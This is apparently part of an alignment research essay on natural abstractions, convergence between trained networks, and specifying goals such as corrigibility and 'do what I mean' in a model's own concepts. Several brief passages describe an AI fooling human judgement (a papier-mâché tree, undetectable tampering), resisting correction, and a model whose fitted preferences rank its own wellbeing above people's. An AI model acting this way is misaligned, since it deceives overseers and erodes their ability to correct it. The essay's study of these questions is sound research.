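The networks of proteins that regulate genes contain a great deal of structure that people can interpret, even though evolution had no reason to make living things understandable. Mutations can easily make almost any of these proteins act on any other, so one might expect random connections, but the networks biologists find look nothing like random ones. Wentworth once expected less interpretable structure in living things, and he recounts in *The Plan − 2023 Version* that a textbook by the systems biologist Uri Alon changed his mind.

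Some facts are hard to summarize, and how well the world can be summarized depends on how much precision one demands. A reader of the 2025 update gave the example of methanol, which freezes at −98 °C. Nobody can explain intuitively why it isn't −96 °C. A simulation of the molecules gives the right number, but a diagram of the reasons would have too many arrows to follow, so nobody draws one. Textbooks therefore give a biased picture, since they contain the diagrams that turned out to be simple. Another reader thought that simple rules might explain why methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −108 °C.

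Margot Stakenborg argues in *An Ontology of Representations* (Stakenborg, 2026) that even the gas is a weaker example than it seems. She points out that physicists make choices when they move from molecules to large-scale quantities. For instance, they calculate a gas's entropy by Boltzmann's method by dividing the continuous range of molecular states into cells, and the answer depends on the cells they choose. She also notes that a gas of molecules and a gas of photons both have a temperature, although they share no microscopic constituents.

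Neither point weakens Wentworth's example much. The total energy of a gas doesn't depend on how anyone divides up its states, and a summary of one system doesn't need the same physical basis in another. Stakenborg's broader argument is harder to answer. Physics has different theories for different scales, and one doesn't always reduce smoothly to another. When the wavelength of light is very short, wave optics should reduce to the simpler ray theory. But where rays focus into a bright line, ray theory predicts infinite brightness, and physicists need concepts that belong to neither theory alone. A learner that observes the world at one scale may therefore form concepts that have no counterpart at another. Current AI systems learn mostly from data about the scale at which people live, so this difficulty may not affect them much yet.

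### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state exact conditions under which one observer's concept must be available to another. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, such as two separate regions of the gas. The derivation needs two measures from information theory. H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known, measured in bits, and I(A; B | C) is how much A and B reveal about each other once C is known. A latent variable L is a natural latent of X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

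- **Mediation:** once L is known, neither part gives any further information about the other, so I(X₁; X₂ | L) = 0.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to determine L, so H(L | X₁) = 0 and H(L | X₂) = 0.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in either region, and once we know that reading, the positions of the molecules in one region don't help us predict those in the other.

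Each condition is easy to meet alone. A complete description of X₁ mediates, because it leaves nothing in X₁ to learn, and a constant such as the number 7 is redundant, because you can determine it without observing anything.

Now suppose that one observer uses a latent L that satisfies mediation, and another uses a latent M that satisfies redundancy. M must then be a function of L. The proof starts from the fact that the information a variable carries about itself is its whole uncertainty, so H(M | L) = I(M; M | L). By redundancy, one copy of M can be computed from X₁ and the other from X₂. A computation can't create information that its input lacks, so the two copies share no more information than X₁ and X₂ do:

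H(M | L) = I(M; M | L) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | L) = 0

The last step is mediation. Uncertainty can't be negative, so H(M | L) is zero, and anyone who knows L can work out M.

Real systems usually meet the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell show that the result degrades gradually. They illustrate this with a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two batches, let L be the bias, and let M be whichever side came up more often in the first batch. (They define M as the median, which comes to the same thing apart from ties.)

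Mediation holds exactly, because the batches are independent once we know the bias. Redundancy holds only approximately. The first batch determines M, but the second batch lets us guess it. If the second batch had 700 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority of heads too. If it had 505, we can't be at all sure. Averaged over every possible result, the remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for the flip of a fair coin. The general theorem adds the error in mediation to twice the error in redundancy, which limits H(M | L) to about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave a tighter limit as an exercise, and it takes one line:

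H(M | L) = I(M; X₂ | L) + H(M | X₂, L) ≤ 0 + 0.058

The first term is zero because M comes from X₁, which is independent of X₂ once we know L. The second term can't exceed the uncertainty that remains when we know X₂ alone.

The majority result M is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. If the first batch had 900 heads, we should expect about 900 in the second, but we couldn't predict that from knowing only that heads won the first batch. The bias comes much closer, because it mediates exactly and we can estimate it from either batch to within roughly 0.03.

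### What the theorem guarantees and assumes

Wentworth and Lorell apply this result to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may use different latents to explain them. Both agents' latents mediate between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants Bob's latent to determine hers, whichever latent he uses. This is guaranteed if her latent is natural, because the derivation above applies with Bob's latent as L and hers as M.

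Wentworth and Lorell also show that Alice can get the guarantee only if her latent is redundant, meaning that it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. Bob's latent could be either X₁ or X₂, since each mediates, and Alice's latent must be a function of whichever he uses. It follows that two natural latents of the same parts always determine each other.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest two intuitive but unproven reasons why learners might use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system with little capacity to pass information along would tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that every part determines, so a system that has to work with missing inputs would tend to track it.

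The theorem's assumptions make it hard to apply to an AI and a human. It requires the two agents to make the same predictions, but a very capable AI would be useful largely because it predicts better than we do. It also requires them to divide the world into the same parts, and that division depends on the choices Stakenborg emphasizes.

Bob's latent also has to explain all the dependence between the parts. In a neural network, perhaps only the complete set of activations does this. The theorem would then guarantee that the human concept is some function of all the activations, but that function might be extremely complicated, with no single direction for a developer to find. Wentworth acknowledges in the 2025 update that natural latents explain a lot about which information a mind needs to pass around, but much less about how it represents that information.

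Finally, a natural latent has to exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be read with certainty from each part alone, and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. Wentworth and Lorell's examples are a gas, a biased die and a random process in which one feature of the state persists while everything else is scrambled. For a target such as user intention, we might take X₁ to be the user's request and X₂ to be their reaction to the result. Intention would be a natural latent if each of these revealed it and they had nothing else in common. But a request and a reaction also share the user's mood, vocabulary and mistaken beliefs, and a vague request may not reveal the intention at all. A better choice of parts might work, but someone would have to find it. Stakenborg accepts the mathematics and disputes only the further claim that the important variables in the world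 are generally natural latents.

Some readers of the 2025 update doubted that a theory this simple could cover human concepts. One compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, where many separate ideas matter.

### Whether trained networks converge

Researchers can test for convergence more directly by comparing networks that different groups trained separately. In the best-known proposal, the Platonic representation hypothesis, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) suggest that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learned from images and others from text.

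To test this, they gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The vision and language models had never been trained together. A model's activations for each input define a point in space, so the researchers could compare how a vision model and a language model arrange their points. One measure finds the ten pictures nearest to each picture in the vision model, then counts how many of their captions are among the ten nearest to that picture's caption in the language model. Another, called centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of points at once. Both measures were higher for more capable language models.

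*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. When a network has many activations per layer and the sample of pictures is small, CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated representations. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so they have more chances to score high by luck.

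Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions among the pictures and repeating the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They then counted only the part of the original score that exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

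Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how close they place them. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. For example, two networks might both place a beagle nearer to a labrador than to a truck, but one might represent the two dogs as nearly identical and the other as only loosely alike.

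*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a similar result. It counts two inputs as a match only if they are related in both models and about equally similar in both. As the two similarities had to be closer to count, agreement fell substantially, and the advantage of larger vision models gradually faded.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with far more data and found that the overlap collapsed unless they increased the number of neighbours in proportion. A beagle's ten nearest neighbours might be the other dogs among a thousand pictures, but among a million they might be beagles in the same pose and light, and the models no longer agree at that level of detail. Agreement also fell when the data didn't match each picture with exactly one caption. They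 concluded that image and text models share broad categories, and that neither stronger language models nor richer captions produce agreement on fine detail.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies conflict partly because their tests differ in strictness. They attribute the collapse at least partly to the test itself, which becomes harder to pass in a larger collection because each item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it.

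Shi and colleagues also question the correction for depth. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend in CKA (0.68) into a strongly negative one (−0.85), and they could predict the drop from properties of each model taken separately. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the correction did not reverse the trend. They regard convergence in overall geometry as an open question.

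It is also unclear whether agreement still grows with capability. Koepke and colleagues found that it levels off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement keeps growing if the captions are clean and informative enough. But the paper also found much less agreement between a vision model and a language model than between two models of the same kind.

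These results support the claim that learners converge, at least on broad categories. But an alignment target needs finer distinctions, such as the one between what the user intends and what the user would approve of. Those two concepts are close together in almost any representation, and the evidence for agreement is weakest at that level of detail. The studies also compare whole arrangements of points, so two models could score well overall and still differ on the concept a developer cares about.

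### Shared world or shared data

The natural abstraction hypothesis attributes convergence to the structure of the world, but Stakenborg attributes it to people's choices about what to record and to networks' shared bias toward simple solutions. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, and language models learn from text that people chose to write. On her account, both form a concept of a car because people photograph and describe cars in consistent ways. She expects a model trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics, or only on astronomical data, to form very different concepts.

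Defenders of convergence can reply that narrow training data produces narrow concepts, and that a model trained on everything would converge. Stakenborg answers that even a collection of every dataset would contain only what people chose to measure, with instruments they designed. She also warns against generalizing from the features that researchers most often find across vision models, such as detectors for edges and curves. Such detectors are close to the mathematically best way to encode small patches of an image, and there is much less evidence that high-level concepts recur across models.

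*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the related assumption that if learners converge because certain representations are the best possible ones, any remaining differences between them must be noise. But some representations might be shared by only some systems, in which case two models could differ without either having learned badly.

One reader of Stakenborg's essay reported experiments that partly support each side. The reader trained a model on which things occur near each other in a sequence. When the collection of text was small enough to memorize, nothing the model learned applied elsewhere, but with a larger collection it formed concepts that also worked on novels it had never seen. Shuffling the order of events removed 95% of the signal, and the same approach worked on data about gene activity. The reader took this as a sign that the world's structure over time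 matters, not only how people tend to describe the world. These are informal results, reported in a comment without enough detail to check them.

If the world produces the convergence, it should survive a change in how developers train models, but if human data produces it, it will last only as long as models learn mainly from human data. Stakenborg expects convergence to remain useful for interpretability in the near term because models still learn mainly from human data, but thinks it depends on training methods that could change.

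AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, mastered chess by playing against itself, without human data. Schut and colleagues searched its activations for concepts that go beyond those in human games. After four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, they got better at solving such positions. So a system can form useful concepts that experts lack, and people can learn at least some of them. The sample was small, and the method could find only concepts that can be taught through examples.

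This is consistent with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which requires the AI to have human concepts but allows it to have others, but it complicates the choice of an alignment target. AlphaZero's closest equivalent to a familiar chess concept might differ from the human one in exactly the positions that grandmasters misjudge. If a developer found a similar mismatch in an AI's concept of human welfare, they would have to decide whether the AI understood welfare better than people do or had formed a different concept.

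### Concepts that depend on the mind that holds them

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that convergence between models does not make their representations interpretable to people. It also describes a more hopeful possibility, the universal representation hypothesis, under which features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match activity in human brains.

Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence from language. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples. So few examples can't single out one meaning from all the possible ones, so the baby must have narrowed the candidates before hearing the word. This is strong evidence that people share many concepts. But people have very similar brains, so it doesn't show that an AI with a different design would share those concepts.

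A commenter on the 2025 update argued that natural abstraction has an exception for concepts such as love, humour and probably consciousness, which may be natural for human minds because of how they are built, but much less natural for an AI. Another commenter distinguished between whether an AI has a concept and whether developers can point to it. A more human-like design would make the AI more likely to have the concept of love, but would not make that concept easier to point to.

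Yudkowsky made a related objection in a 2024 discussion with Wentworth. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons belong to the external world and any good predictor needs them. He expects more divergence in concepts about possible actions, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on how the mind using them works. His example is "easy to understand", which depends on how much effort a particular mind has to make. An AI without anything like effort might instead classify problems by how well each of seven different methods works on them. Yudkowsky considers both corrigibility and human values heavily reflective.

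Others in the discussion replied that an AI doesn't need to share people's inner workings to represent their values. They argued that it needs a model of those values to predict what people will do and write, just as knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps someone predict students' mistakes. One participant expected an AI to represent even the values people would hold after further thought, since people's values change fairly predictably as they grow up.

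This reply works best for concepts that are reflective for us but not for the AI. "What this person finds easy to understand" depends on that person's mind, which is part of the AI's environment. Human writing contains a lot of evidence about what people find easy to understand, so a model trained on it should learn to represent this concept. Corrigibility is different because it concerns the AI's own dispositions. Whether a plan would leave developers able to correct the AI depends partly on what the AI would later do to resist them. Human writing describes loyal assistants and people who accept criticism, but it contains much less evidence about how a particular AI would respond to an attempt to modify it. Yudkowsky's objection therefore seems stronger for corrigibility than for human values.

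To predict people well, an AI may need several concepts that could reasonably be called "human values". People's choices often don't match the values they profess, so the AI would need to represent both. It might also represent what people would endorse on reflection. Even if the AI has all of these concepts, developers still have to decide which one they mean.

### Fuzzy boundaries

Many familiar concepts have no sharp boundary. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might hold that two people were never married, while their friends would say they were. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warned about this fuzziness. If people disagree about where a concept applies, it isn't obvious what a matching internal concept would be.

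One way to handle such concepts is to treat them as clusters, groups of cases that resemble one another in many respects. In the 2025 update, Wentworth lists particular clusterings among the things that the conditions for natural latents can help pin down. For example, X₁ and X₂ could be two large groups of trees, and L could be the statistics of trees in general, such as typical height, materials and branching pattern. Either group is enough to estimate these statistics closely. Once we know them, we can learn almost nothing more about one group from the details of the other, provided the trees are not close relatives or neighbours. Adding or removing a few tall shrubs hardly changes the statistics, so two observers could agree very closely on the cluster while disagreeing about whether a particular shrub belongs to it.

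A commenter on the update objected that natural latents lump together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular rigid object and a category like "tree". The mathematics can treat both as variables that several observations determine, but a developer needs to know whether a structure inside a model represents a particular object or a category. For example, an AI meant to protect a particular forest should not just protect trees in general.

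The cluster view also works better for some concepts than for others. There are billions of trees, so the statistics are stable and the doubtful cases make little difference. There are many marriages too, but a model that learned from legal records and one that learned from religious texts might form somewhat different clusters. A good long-term future for humanity has no past examples. An AI could form that concept only by extending others, such as health, freedom and friendship, to circumstances where nobody has yet applied them.

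## Writing an alignment target in a model's own concepts

### Finding a concept and composing one

Developers who want to make a concept a model's goal may find that the model already represents it in a form they can use. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gives the example of trees. Several kinds of network trained only to predict their data represent a tree by the activation of one neuron, or by a direction that involves a few neurons. But a system can predict trees very well without representing them so simply. For example, a physics simulation could track every particle in a forest, but anyone who wanted to locate the trees in it would first have to define a tree in terms of particles.

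If a model has no single concept for the target, developers have to compose it from concepts the model does have. In a 2023 example from the alignment researcher Stephen Fowler, developers want at least one human to stay alive, but the AI has no concept of a human. It does have the concepts "featherless" and "biped", so the developers use Plato's definition of a human and make the goal "there is at least one featherless biped". A plucked chicken satisfies this goal, so they change it to "there is at least one featherless biped that is not a chicken".

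The new goal is still wrong, because a plucked turkey satisfies it and a person who has lost a leg doesn't. Developers can keep adding conditions, but each one corrects only a mistake that somebody has thought of. Fowler concluded that the description of a target is very short if the AI shares our concepts and long if it doesn't. He therefore expected shared concepts to reduce the amount of data that alignment requires.

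### Description length

A target's description length is the number of bits, or yes/no choices, that it takes to pick the target out from everything else one could write in the same concepts. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has found a million features in a model. Each yes/no choice can halve the number of candidates, so picking one feature takes log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits. Picking an operator such as "and", "not" or "at least one" from a list of eight takes 3 bits. An expression with k features and m operators therefore costs roughly

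20k + 3m bits

If the model has the concept "human", the goal "at least one human" takes 23 bits to write, 20 for the feature and 3 for the operator. "At least one featherless biped" takes 46 bits because it has two features and needs a second operator, "and", to join them. Each exception adds 26 bits for a feature, an "and" and a "not". The goal that excludes chickens therefore takes 72 bits, and a goal with ten exceptions takes 306.

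A longer description also takes more data to find. If developers choose an expression because it fits a set of labelled examples, they are choosing from about 2ᵇ expressions of length b. By a standard result in learning theory, there is a 99% chance that every expression that fits all n examples will be wrong in at most 1% of new cases, provided that

n ≥ 100 × (0.693b + 4.6)

This comes to about 2,000 examples for the 23-bit goal, 5,500 for the 72-bit goal and 22,000 for the one with ten exceptions. The guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the examples. Examples from ordinary life contain very few plucked chickens, so even 22,000 of them might not reveal that the exception is missing. The same limitation affected the reporter in the diamond vault, whose training scenarios never included undetectable tampering.

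Description length depends on the dictionary as well as on the target. Doubling the size of the dictionary adds only one bit per feature to a description, and the larger dictionary might include a concept that developers previously had to compose from other features. But developers could describe any target in 20 bits by training a new feature for it and adding that feature to the dictionary. A short description is therefore informative about the model only if the model formed the features itself and uses them in its computation.

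A complicated concept can also have a short description. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (Ruthenis, 2023) proposes reading an AI's model of the world and using the concepts in it to define a goal. A commenter on the post thought the claim that values are natural abstractions conflicted with the common view that human values are complex and fragile, so that getting a small detail wrong would ruin the result. Ruthenis replied that human psychology is complex and fragile too, and that an advanced AI would still have to represent it to make good predictions. The complexity would be in how the AI computes the concept, and a developer could refer to the result with a single feature.

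### Direct and indirect specification

To specify human values directly, developers would list the things people value, such as health, friendship and freedom, with a weight for each. A list of a thousand items would take about 31,000 bits, including 8 bits for each weight and 3 for the operator that joins each item to the rest. The list would still not capture how the items depend on each other. For example, people may value a long life much less if they have to spend it alone.

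Wentworth once put the probability that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85% or higher, but he was less certain about human values themselves. If he is right about the things people care about, a model probably has concepts for them, but it might still have no single structure that weighs them as people do.

An indirect specification refers to something that determines the content and leaves the model to fill in that content. For example, "what this person wants" takes two features, one for the person and one for wanting, and an operator to connect them, which total about 43 bits. The specification can be short for the same reason that people can refer to "the winner of the next election" without knowing who that will be.

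The short expression relies heavily on the model's concept of wanting. If that concept includes passing cravings as well as considered wishes, the AI will pursue both. Developers can read a list of values and notice a missing value or a weight that looks wrong. With an indirect specification, they have to check how the model works out what someone wants, including for people and situations they haven't considered.

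A short description can still be very hard to find. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023) recounts an argument by Collin Burns, one of the researchers who developed contrast-consistent search. Suppose someone had the correct answers to a list of questions that people can't yet answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Those answers would distinguish a model's representation of the truth from its representation of what people believe. That first representation therefore has a description no longer than the list, but nobody has the answers needed to write it.

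The same post points out that a short description can take a lot of computation to apply. A few words can specify the solution to a difficult problem, but that solution might be extremely complicated when written as a neural network. Asking the AI for "the actual thing" in plain language wouldn't necessarily help. The post imagines a person in a room with a computer that simulates the world molecule by molecule. The person may understand that we are asking about the real situation, but they still have to work it out from the molecules. A model that never needed to do this during training may not have learned how.

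### Comparing the candidates

Ruthenis lists several goals that developers might be able to specify once they could read an AI's model of the world. Besides human values, corrigibility and "do what I mean", he suggests "the process of moral philosophy", or whatever process people use to work out what they value. The AI would help people complete that process and then pursue the result. If none of these goals could be specified, he thinks researchers could still study the world model for insights without giving it any goal.

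The table adds human mimicry, which Wentworth also considered, and lists each target in as few words as possible. The counts are based on the assumption that the model has one feature for each main word.

| Target | Expression | Features | What the model has to fill in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human values, specified directly | Each thing people value, with its weight | A thousand or more | How to weigh them in unfamiliar cases |
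| Human values, specified indirectly | What people would endorse after reflection | 3 | Whose reflection counts and where it would lead |
| Do what I mean | What this user intends by this instruction | 3 | The intention behind each instruction |
| Corrigibility | Those responsible can still correct this AI | 3 | Which of its own actions would get in the way |
| Human mimicry | What this person would do in this situation | 3 | The person's behaviour, mistakes included |

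The direct list is hundreds of times longer than any of the other expressions, which are all about the same length. Description length is therefore a good reason to prefer indirect specification, but it hardly helps developers choose between the indirect targets. That choice depends on whether the model has a suitable concept for each word in the target.

Ruthenis was most confident about "do what I mean", which he thought would almost certainly be tractable. Developers who could read an unfamiliar world model would have learned to translate between its concepts and their own, and they could build the same method into the AI to translate their instructions. A related argument is that any advanced agent constantly has to turn brief, high-level descriptions into detailed plans, so it should already have concepts and procedures for doing this. Wentworth largely accepted the argument but questioned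 how safe the target would be. Ruthenis also called it potentially dangerous, because the AI would follow the intentions of whoever gave the orders.

His argument assumes that interpretability has already succeeded, so it doesn't show that "what the user intends" is easy to find in a model today. An AI might also interpret instructions well without having a concept of interpreting them well, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Developers would then have to find and reuse a procedure that no single feature represents and that may be spread over many parts of the network.

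Ruthenis initially thought "what this agent values" might be a natural concept for any AI that has to model other agents. He worried that people are too incoherent and philosophically confused for their values to be anything definite. In the later discussion, he said he did not particularly expect human values to be a natural abstraction, and that moral philosophy, "do what I mean" and corrigibility were more plausible candidates and much less complex.

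In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth guessed that user intention and human mimicry are easier to express than human values, but gave no reason. One likely reason is that models trained on human writing learn to predict what particular people will write, and representing those people's intentions often helps. Mimicry is closest to the training task, since a language model already computes what a given author would probably write next. Developers may only need to specify the author and the situation. Mimicry becomes difficult if the situation is unlike anything in the training data. For example, an AI asked to imitate researchers who work on a problem for a thousand years has no records of such researchers to learn from.

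Corrigibility might have a short expression for a different reason. Wentworth thought it would be mathematically simple, unlike human values, if the idea worked out at all. But a model could still lack a mathematically simple concept if predicting human writing didn't require it.

Readers of Ruthenis's post disagreed about how much could be found in a model. One was very optimistic about finding representations of objects such as chairs but very pessimistic about abstract things such as human values. This reader also had doubts about "human", especially if the concept had to include people emulated on computers. That doubt matters for indirect specification because every expression in the table refers to a person or people. Another reader preferred to target defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings, which nobody had listed. They considered this much less ambitious than human values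 and less unnatural than corrigibility.

Another objection builds on the post's example of an AI that could sort people by nationality, profession or political movement. Each system is useful, but nobody can recover the concept of a mathematician from concepts of nationalities. The objector inferred that, depending on its training, an AI might have several concepts that roughly match the one people mean and lack others entirely. Developers would then have to influence which concepts a model learned, because they could not expect to find a good goal in an arbitrary model. Ruthenis agreed that an AI would learn only the systems it had a use for. He thought that human values might be as muddled as the objector feared but that the other targets should be more definite.

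### Which human values

Even if a model has a concept of human values, that concept may be of how people judge things now, mistakes included. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* explains this with the concept of a tree. People use some mental procedure to decide whether an object is a tree, and a good enough fake can fool it. A model that predicts people has to represent this procedure, because it has to predict that they will call the fake a tree.

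People also mean more by "tree" than their current procedure for identifying trees. If they studied biology, they would correct some of their mistakes and endorse the corrections. One could define "actually a tree" as the result of continuing to learn in this way. But the learning might never settle on an answer, might settle on a wrong one, or might take far too long. This definition is also much less useful than the current procedure for predicting what people will say today.

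The post applies the same reasoning to human values. If developers retarget an AI at the procedure people currently use to judge outcomes, the AI can succeed by fooling that procedure. A familiar example is an AI that fills the universe with pictures of smiling people. An ideal concept might still be available if it also helps the AI predict the rest of the world, or is easy to derive from concepts that do. "Actually a tree" has a good chance of meeting this condition because real trees, unlike fakes, grow, burn and drop seeds. Knowing which outcomes people would endorse after reflection could help an AI predict what people will do, but it is less clear what else it would help predict.

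One reader expected the problem to disappear once models learned from human feedback in real situations. A model rewarded for cutting down trees would have to learn which things in the world are trees. The author answered that the model could still fool the person giving feedback, for example by cutting down the tree and putting up one made of papier-mâché.

Another reader asked whether people's current judgements might be good enough if the aim was an honest, corrigible AI that helps build a successor and doesn't optimize too hard. The author found this plausible and said the argument was about AI far beyond human ability. The argument therefore has less force against "do what I mean" for limited tasks, where a person can usually recognize a misunderstanding after seeing the result and correct it.

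The same reader pointed out that human societies drift too, and might end up very far from anything we now call ideal. The author replied that people's ethical views let them endorse some kinds of change and reject others. Developers could use this reply in a specification only if the model had a concept of endorsed change. That concept is harder to learn from records of behaviour, because people often disagree about whether a past change in values was an improvement.

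A concept of human values might also represent some people better than others. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that training mostly on English text can skew models towards the values of Western, educated and wealthy societies. This bias may persist in models that learn from several languages. "What people value" might then refer to the average view in the training data, which may differ from the views of the people the AI affects.

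### Moral concepts in language models

Some features related to values are easy to find. A reader of Ruthenis's post pointed out that even very small language networks contain clear signals of whether a text is positive or negative. The reader suggested that such a signal measures how well a situation fits someone's values. The signal does show what a writer likes, but it doesn't combine different people's interests into a judgement of what is good, since a burglar pleased with a theft can write as positively as a satisfied customer.

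By 2023, researchers had also found that adding certain directions to a model's activations made its answers more truthful. Yu and colleagues applied a similar method to moral concepts. They used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they collected about 200 short scenarios, many written by a language model and checked by people. They then found a direction for each foundation at every layer by averaging a model's activations over these scenarios and subtracting its average over contrasting ones.

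They did this for seven pairs of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained to follow instructions. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, none of which had helped to build the directions. In all seven base models, each of the five directions distinguished posts about its foundation from a baseline about social conventions. The researchers concluded that models acquire this moral structure by predicting text, and that later training modifies it.

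The separation between the two groups of scores was modest, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the best layer. If both groups formed bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.71 would give an AUROC of about 0.69, meaning that even the best direction would rank a relevant post above a baseline one only about 69% of the time. Reddit posts are messy and people label them imperfectly, so these results may underestimate what the models represent. The separation is still weak for a structure that developers might want to use as a goal.

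Instruction training changed the directions differently in different models. At the layer where the base model separated the posts best, it increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, but reduced the separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, by between 0.09 and 0.34. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the direction pointed the wrong way at 33% of layers, ranking the typical moral post below the baseline. After instruction training, this happened at only 4% of layers. Developers would therefore need to recheck any expression they had written for the base model after training it further.

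Yu and colleagues also showed that the models use these directions. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding more of a direction to the activations steadily strengthened the model's agreement with that foundation on a moral questionnaire, and subtracting it weakened the agreement. Steering also changed answers about political ideology, in line with the known association between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers took this as evidence of a shared internal structure. A developer who wanted more loyalty without a change in politics would consider the political shift a side effect.

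These directions represent what a moral concern is about rather than what is good. The scenarios describe violations, so in a scenario about care, someone typically gets hurt. When the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break down the care direction in one Llama model, they found groups of features for physical suffering and emotional distress. An AI that sought outcomes that strongly activated those features might cause suffering. A developer would need a concept closer to "nobody suffers", or would have to build one by adding a "not".

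### What models themselves prefer

Other researchers have looked for values in the choices that models make. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. They asked each question in both orders so that a habit of choosing the first option would not distort the results. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and fitted these numbers so that the model would choose x over y with probability

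P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the difference into a probability using the bell curve. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 1, the model should choose x over y about 76% of the time. If a model's choices were random or circular, no set of average utilities and variances would predict them well.

The fit was better in larger models. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models. Linear probes could also predict an outcome's utility from the activations it produced, and in larger models they came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models on religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices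 set aside for testing, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

These results support the claim that models contain consistent, readable information about what they would choose. But an alignment target should represent what people value, and a model's own preferences can be quite different. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A developer who made the utility direction the goal would be telling the AI to pursue these preferences more consistently.

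It is also uncertain how far such preferences guide behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. The 2026 replication argues that a model's preferences can fail to act as incentives. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gave models decisions with uncertain outcomes and inferred their preferences from their choices. These inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

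*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) studied how models choose which task to complete, a preference they can act on more directly. The researchers fitted utilities to the choices of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They trained a probe on 4,000 tasks, used another 1,000 to adjust it, and kept 1,000 for testing. An earlier post on the work, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reports that the utilities were stable, with three repetitions of the procedure correlating with the original at 0.94. The model strongly preferred mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests.

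A probe that predicts these preferences may have learned only that the model usually chooses mathematics problems. The post raises this possibility, which is another case of two concepts that match on nearly all the data. The researchers therefore tested whether the probe's output changed when the model's evaluation of the same task changed, and whether steering along the probe's direction altered the model's choices. They concluded that the direction represents an evaluation. The evaluation reversed when the model adopted an evil persona, so it seems to belong to whichever character the model is playing.

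Researchers have used at least three different things as representations of value: the moral subject of a text, the mood of its writer and the model's own preferences. None of these represents what people would endorse or what the current user intends. Developers might be able to build an alignment target from the moral concepts, but they would need a way to combine them.

### Adding features and combining them logically

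The simplest way to combine features is to add their directions, as Yu and colleagues did. For each foundation, they added the ten sparse-autoencoder features closest to the direction they had already found, then steered with the sum. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation, the sum changed the questionnaire answers more than the original direction did.

This result shows how much shorter a description in the model's own features can be. Choosing ten features from a million, in any order, takes about 180 bits. The original direction, in a layer of four thousand activations, takes about 32,000 bits at 8 bits per number. But the researchers needed the original direction to find the ten features, and they had built that direction from labelled scenarios. A stronger effect on a questionnaire also doesn't show that the sum represents care or fairness more accurately.

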